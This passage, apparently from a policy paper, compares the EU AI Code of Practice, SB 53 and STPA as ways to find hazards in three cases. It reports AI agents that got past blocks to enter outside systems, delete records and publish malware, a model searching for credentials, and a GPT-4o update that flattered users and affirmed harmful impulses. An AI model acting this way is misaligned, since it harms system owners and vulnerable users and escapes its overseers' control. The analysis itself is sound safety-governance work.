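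This section compares what a competent developer would probably have found in each case using the Code's list, the Code's open search, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, and an analysis that starts from losses, such as STPA. The comparison is made with hindsight, and anyone who knows how a case ended will find the right hazard much more easily than the people who had to look for it beforehand. Hindsight helps STPA most, because the analyst chooses the losses and draws the diagram. The ChatGPT update also came before the Code and SB 53, so the comparison treats both as if they already applied.

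### A model that was very good at hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new model Claude Mythos Preview, citing a large increase in the model's hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could secure their software.

This danger clearly belongs under the Code's entry on cyber offence, so a signatory would have to test for it, set risk tiers and hold the model back if the risk was unacceptable. The Code's suggested safeguards, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, include limiting access to vetted users at first and widening it gradually, which is close to what Anthropic did.

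A developer that has already named a risk category can have tests and specialists ready when a model suddenly improves. Established tests also help outsiders check the developer's claims.

Anthropic might have made the same decision without the Code. It had included cyber offence in its compliance framework the previous December, but the AI Office could not yet enforce the Act, and many people in the industry were already worried about hacking. The case is better evidence that a named risk category with good tests can work than that a regulator has to name the category.

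The Code's open-ended risk identification would have added little here, because a developer considering risks to critical infrastructure would have identified the same danger, but in more steps.

SB 53 covers only part of it. An attack that the model carried out alone could count, and damage of over $1 billion is easy to imagine. But an attack that a criminal closely directed probably would not count. A developer that tested only for unsupervised attacks could therefore underestimate how much the model would help a skilled hacker.

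Analysts starting from losses, such as the failure of a hospital's network, might have written the hazard as "attackers can exploit flaws faster than system owners can repair them". This hazard depends on the repair teams as well as the model, but a test of hacking ability measures only the model. STPA would have directed attention to the defenders, though Anthropic evidently considered them anyway, since it gave them early access.

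Tests of hacking ability show what a model can do when asked to attack, but reveal less about when it might attack a system that nobody meant it to touch. Anthropic later noted that Mythos Preview had sometimes acted recklessly, for example by searching for users' credentials. The company regarded the intrusions by other Claude models as more severe cases of this known problem.

### Agents that entered other people's systems

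On 18 June 2026, OpenAI's research team used an internal model to look into public spending on medicines. In *Press conference* (2026), Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the model was repeatedly blocked, then gained unauthorised access to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public mailbox.

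Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" because the agent had reached aggregated statistics and not anyone's medical records (Xinhua, *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable*, 2026). He was more concerned that nobody had asked the agent to break in. OpenAI acknowledged that its models "took actions we did not intend" (ABC News, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*, 2026).

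Anthropic's four incidents happened during cybersecurity tests. The company told its models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real company's user data and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security company's database. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped after identifying them as real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

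The Code's entry on cyber offence fits the Medicare case poorly. It covers "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", whereas one agent entered a weakly protected statistics portal while doing research. The entry on loss of control fits better. It covers losing the ability to reliably direct a model, even if people can still shut it down, and lists misalignment with human intent as one cause.

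Anthropic's incidents are harder to classify because the company had asked the models to attack something. A developer could argue that the models followed their instructions and that the faulty test environment was to blame. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had also been misaligned. They had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and kept pursuing their tasks even when this could cause harm. But they had not tried to hide their actions, and they had not pursued goals beyond the exercises.

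Both of the Code's entries are therefore relevant to the Claude incidents. The models' hacking ability made the intrusions possible, and poor control over its use allowed them to happen. A developer that assigned each risk to a separate team could miss the combination. The cyber team would ask whether the model could break into a network, while the loss-of-control team might look for attempts to escape or deceive people.

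The list would have made a developer study the right subjects, but that was not enough. Anthropic already tested its models for misalignment before releasing them, and those tests did not reveal a problem this severe. It had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real and had no intended solution within the exercise's limits. In one of the tests it later built to recreate parts of the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how well such simulations predict real behaviour, but the figures suggest the tendency was common enough to find beforehand if someone had thought of the scenario.

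The Code's open search could have helped with this. Its sources of risk include access to tools, the level of human oversight, and "lawlessness" (acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or to other people's legally protected interests). An analyst considering privacy might have asked what an agent with internet access and little supervision would do when a website refused its request, which is very close to the Medicare case. But the Code leaves it to developers to combine risks and sources in this way, and a developer that had already filed the subject under loss of control might have seen no need.

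The open search is more useful after the first incident, because developers must consider serious incidents and near misses involving similar models. This works only if developers hear about those events quickly. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a Chinese business news report, says the European Parliament's rapporteur for the AI Act complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two further incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later.

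Under the Code, a signatory must send the AI Office an initial report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. A developer that monitors its agents poorly may therefore have longer to report. A developer could also argue that a breach like the Medicare one was not serious.

None of these incidents appears to have come near SB 53's harm threshold. No one has reported a death or injury, and closing a statistics portal and moving its data would not cost $1 billion. The models' conduct is much closer to the kinds of conduct listed in the law's definition. An agent that enters a government server without meaningful oversight has arguably carried out a cyberattack, and one that ignores the limits of its task may have evaded its user's control.

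The duty to report critical safety incidents probably didn't apply either. In the text on AGORA, three of the four types of incident require an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires no physical harm, but the model must deceive its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to elicit it and show that catastrophic risk is materially higher. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, and the Australian government's account mentions no deception of OpenAI.

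Still, SB 53 defines a risk, and a minor incident can be evidence of a serious risk. If an agent will break into a statistics portal to finish a report, its developer should ask what it might do to a payment network. SB 53's requirements on internal use would cover a research model like the one in the Medicare case, but only if the developer thought a much more damaging incident was foreseeable.

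An analysis that starts from losses wouldn't depend on that judgement. The losses could include damage to other people's data and systems, and the hazard would be an agent acting on a system without the owner's permission. The amount of damage in any one case wouldn't matter at this stage. Analysts would then ask when an instruction to start a task could be unsafe.

For a cybersecurity exercise, the analysts might consider whether the environment was isolated from the internet, whether the model could easily tell it was in a simulation, and whether the task had a permitted solution. These three conditions give eight combinations. One is a connected environment with no permitted solution and mixed signals about whether it is a simulation, which is close to the exercise Anthropic had never run. The three conditions are easy to choose in hindsight, but before the incidents the analysts might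 have left out the first because everybody believed the test environment was isolated.

### What OpenAI's tests missed in April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company had seen that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

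OpenAI did not say how many people, if any, the update had harmed, but the danger was plausible. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites an example from Bloomberg in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT provided them.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward a model for good replies during training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been restraining the model's tendency to agree. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

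Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally gave good results, but none of the tests it used to approve updates measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about subjects such as suicide and health. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version.

Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that research had not become part of the approval process. OpenAI chose to trust the users' positive response over the testers' impressions, and later said this was "the wrong call".

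The Code's four listed risks would probably not have changed the result. Harmful manipulation requires "strategic distortion" aimed at a large population or important decision-makers. ChatGPT reached a very large population, but nobody was using the update to push those people towards a particular belief. Loss of control doesn't fit well either. The model behaved in a way OpenAI did not intend, but OpenAI could still change it and replaced it within days.

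SB 53 would have missed the case. Flattering a vulnerable person is not expert help with a weapon, one of the listed crimes committed without human oversight, or an escape from control. Even if many users had died, their deaths would probably have been separate incidents rather than the single incident the law requires.

### Public mental health in the Code's open search

Suppose OpenAI had signed the Code and GPT-4o counted as a model with systemic risk. OpenAI would first have had to decide whether the update required a new risk assessment. Under Measure 7.6, an update requires one if it materially undermines the case for accepting the model's risks, for instance because further training has materially altered the model's propensities. OpenAI expected the update to be "fairly subtle" and did not announce it in advance. A developer with that expectation could have kept its previous assessment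 without starting a new search for risks.

If the search had gone ahead, Measure 2.1, point (1)(a), would have required OpenAI to compile a list of possible systemic risks. Public health is one of the five types of risk, and public mental health is among the examples that signatories must draw on. OpenAI also had relevant information from its staff's discussions, its research on emotional reliance and its testers' impressions. A competent team would probably have listed something like "the model reinforces dangerous beliefs or impulses in vulnerable users".

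The issue would come up at this step under the Code, even if nobody had yet noticed a fault in the update. A search before GPT-4o's first release in May 2024 might also have identified it, but as a less urgent concern. OpenAI wrote that it had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice as recently as a year before the update.

In point (1)(b), OpenAI would have analysed the risk's nature and sources. The risk has at least three of the six contributing characteristics:

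- It grows with the model's reach, and 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.
- It can appear quickly, since the new version reached users within two days.
- Its effects can be permanent. OpenAI could restore an old model in a day, but it could not undo a suicide or a ruined marriage.

The relevant sources of risk include the ability to persuade, misalignment with human intent, the number of users and the vulnerability of the people affected. Studying the last two would probably have led the team to ask how many users were lonely, ill or in distress. If the model reinforced a dangerous belief in one in 10,000 of its 500 million weekly users (an invented rate), it would affect 50,000 people.

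OpenAI would then have decided, under point (1)(c), whether the risk was systemic. The mental health risk would have faced three legal tests.

The requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities is the one most likely to have excluded this risk. Under the more convincing reading, OpenAI would have asked whether the most advanced models made the danger significantly worse. A developer would have a strong argument that they did not. OpenAI solved the problem by returning to an earlier version of the same model, so the difference seems to have come from the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities. GPT-4o was also almost a year old, and the most advanced models were newer.

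One could reasonably reply that sycophancy is more dangerous in a capable model because, unlike a crude chatbot that can also flatter people, it can remember their troubles, follow a long conversation and argue persuasively for what they want to hear. Showing this would require evidence that people rely on advanced models more than on weaker ones, or follow their advice more often. OpenAI's approval process didn't test for sycophancy, so the company would have had little evidence of this kind. A developer could therefore reject the risk partly because it had never measured it.

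The risk would have been more likely to pass the test of significant impact on the Union market, because of ChatGPT's reach and the foreseeable harm to public health. But if only economic effects counted, OpenAI would have had to estimate costs that were hard to predict before the release.

The risk less clearly meets the requirement that its impact could spread across the value chain. OpenAI released this update in ChatGPT, its own product, so the harm would have reached users directly instead of through other companies' products. But a counselling app built on the same version would have had the same fault, so the risk should probably have met the requirement.

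If OpenAI had decided that the risk failed any of the three tests, the Code would not have required a scenario, an evaluation or a safeguard for it. If the risk had passed all three, OpenAI would have had to test the model's relevant tendencies with state-of-the-art methods and justify why the risk was acceptable. OpenAI added this kind of testing to its approval process after the withdrawal. It could also have set a limit on how often the model endorsed a dangerous plan, because the Code allows criteria other than capability tiers for unlisted risks.

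A signatory could still reconsider a risk it had rejected. If it learns that its model led to serious harm to a person's mental health, it must report the harm within 15 days and consider the incident when it next compiles possible risks. But someone would already have been seriously hurt, and the risk would have to pass the same legal tests again.

### The same update, starting from losses

An STPA of ChatGPT could start with two losses. L-1 is that someone dies or suffers a serious injury, and L-2 is that someone's mental health gets worse. Two hazards follow:

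- H-1: the model reinforces a user's dangerous belief, impulse or emotion (L-1, L-2).
- H-2: a user in distress relies on the model instead of people who could help (L-1, L-2).

Neither hazard description includes a cause, such as a badly chosen reward signal. The safety constraint for H-1 is that the model must not reinforce dangerous beliefs, impulses or emotions, whether or not the user likes the reply. Analysts could write this constraint without knowing anything about the April update.

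OpenAI's account contains enough detail to sketch the control structure. This simplified version leaves out outside bodies such as regulators.

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve releases | Releasing and withdrawing updates | Test scores, testers' impressions and results of small trials |
| Training team | The reward signals and how much each one counts | Test scores and users' ratings |
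| Training process | How the model tends to reply | Scores from the reward signals |
| Model | What it writes to a user | The user's messages and, for some users, stored memories |

Drawing this structure makes it easier to see that OpenAI's small trials could not serve as an independent check on the model. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and the trials also measured such ratings, so a model that had learned to please users would naturally do well in them. The people approving the release also had no direct measure of how conversations affected users' well-being.

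The analysts would next consider how each control action could be unsafe.

| Action | Missing | Given in the wrong situation | Given at the wrong time | Stopped too soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward a reply | No reward for disagreeing with a dangerous plan (H-1) | Reward for a reply that a user likes because it endorses a dangerous plan (H-1) | Reward comes before anyone can know how the reply affected the user (H-1, H-2) | Main reward signal loses influence while the model still needs it (H-1) |
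| Release an update | No release of a correction for a harmful version (H-1) | Release of a version that encourages dangerous impulses (H-1) | Release before anyone investigates testers' concerns (H-1) | Release of a correction stops before it reaches every user (H-1) |
| Withdraw an update | No withdrawal after reports of harmful replies (H-1) | Return to an older version with the same fault (H-1) | Withdrawal comes after users have acted on harmful advice (H-1) | Some users keep the harmful version (H-1) |

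Several entries closely match what happened. A loss scenario explaining the release of a harmful version might read: "The people approving the update believe it is safe because users like it. No test measures sycophancy, and no rule tells them what to do when expert testers disagree with the trial." Analysts could turn this into requirements that the company test for sycophancy before every release and delay a release until someone has investigated the testers' concerns.

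OpenAI later adopted similar measures. It began adding sycophancy tests to its approval process and promised to block releases over behavioural problems even when the numbers looked good. The STPA could therefore produce useful safeguards, but in this case it drew on OpenAI's explanation of the failure. A team working in March 2025 would probably have produced a much longer list of unsafe actions and might have ranked these low.

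The team might also never have listed mental health as a loss. Personal advice was not a primary focus for OpenAI at the time, and STPA lets a company's managers decide which losses to consider. If they had included only mass deaths, STPA would have missed the problem, as SB 53 did. The Code at least names public mental health, so a signatory can't easily claim that nobody thought of it.

The two methods would therefore have identified the issue at similar points but treated it differently afterwards. Under the Code, it would have appeared in the list of possible risks, and the legal tests could then have removed it. Under STPA, it would have appeared once analysts chose the losses and wrote the hazards. STPA has no test that removes a hazard on the grounds that older models also pose it, though managers could still have decided to accept the hazard or postpone dealing with it.

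Better identification might not have been enough, since some of OpenAI's staff already suspected something was wrong. They lacked a test to confirm it and a rule to make their suspicion count against a popular update. Both the later stages of the Code and STPA could have supplied these, if the risk had reached that point in the process.

The table gives the most likely result of each approach.

| Case | Code's list | Code's open search | SB 53's definition | Analysis starting from losses |
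|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview | Finds it under cyber offence and requires tests and tiers | Finds it but adds little | Covers unsupervised attacks above the harm threshold, but probably not attacks that people closely direct | Finds it and also considers how quickly defenders can repair flaws |
| Agents entering outside systems | Covers it mainly under loss of control, but the developer must still think of the right scenario | Could suggest the scenario, and must take account of earlier incidents | Conduct probably fits, but the actual harm was far below the threshold | Treats unauthorised access as a hazard even if the damage is small |
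| GPT-4o update | Probably misses it | Raises it under public mental health, but the test of high-impact capabilities probably removes it | Misses it | Finds it if the losses include harm to mental health |
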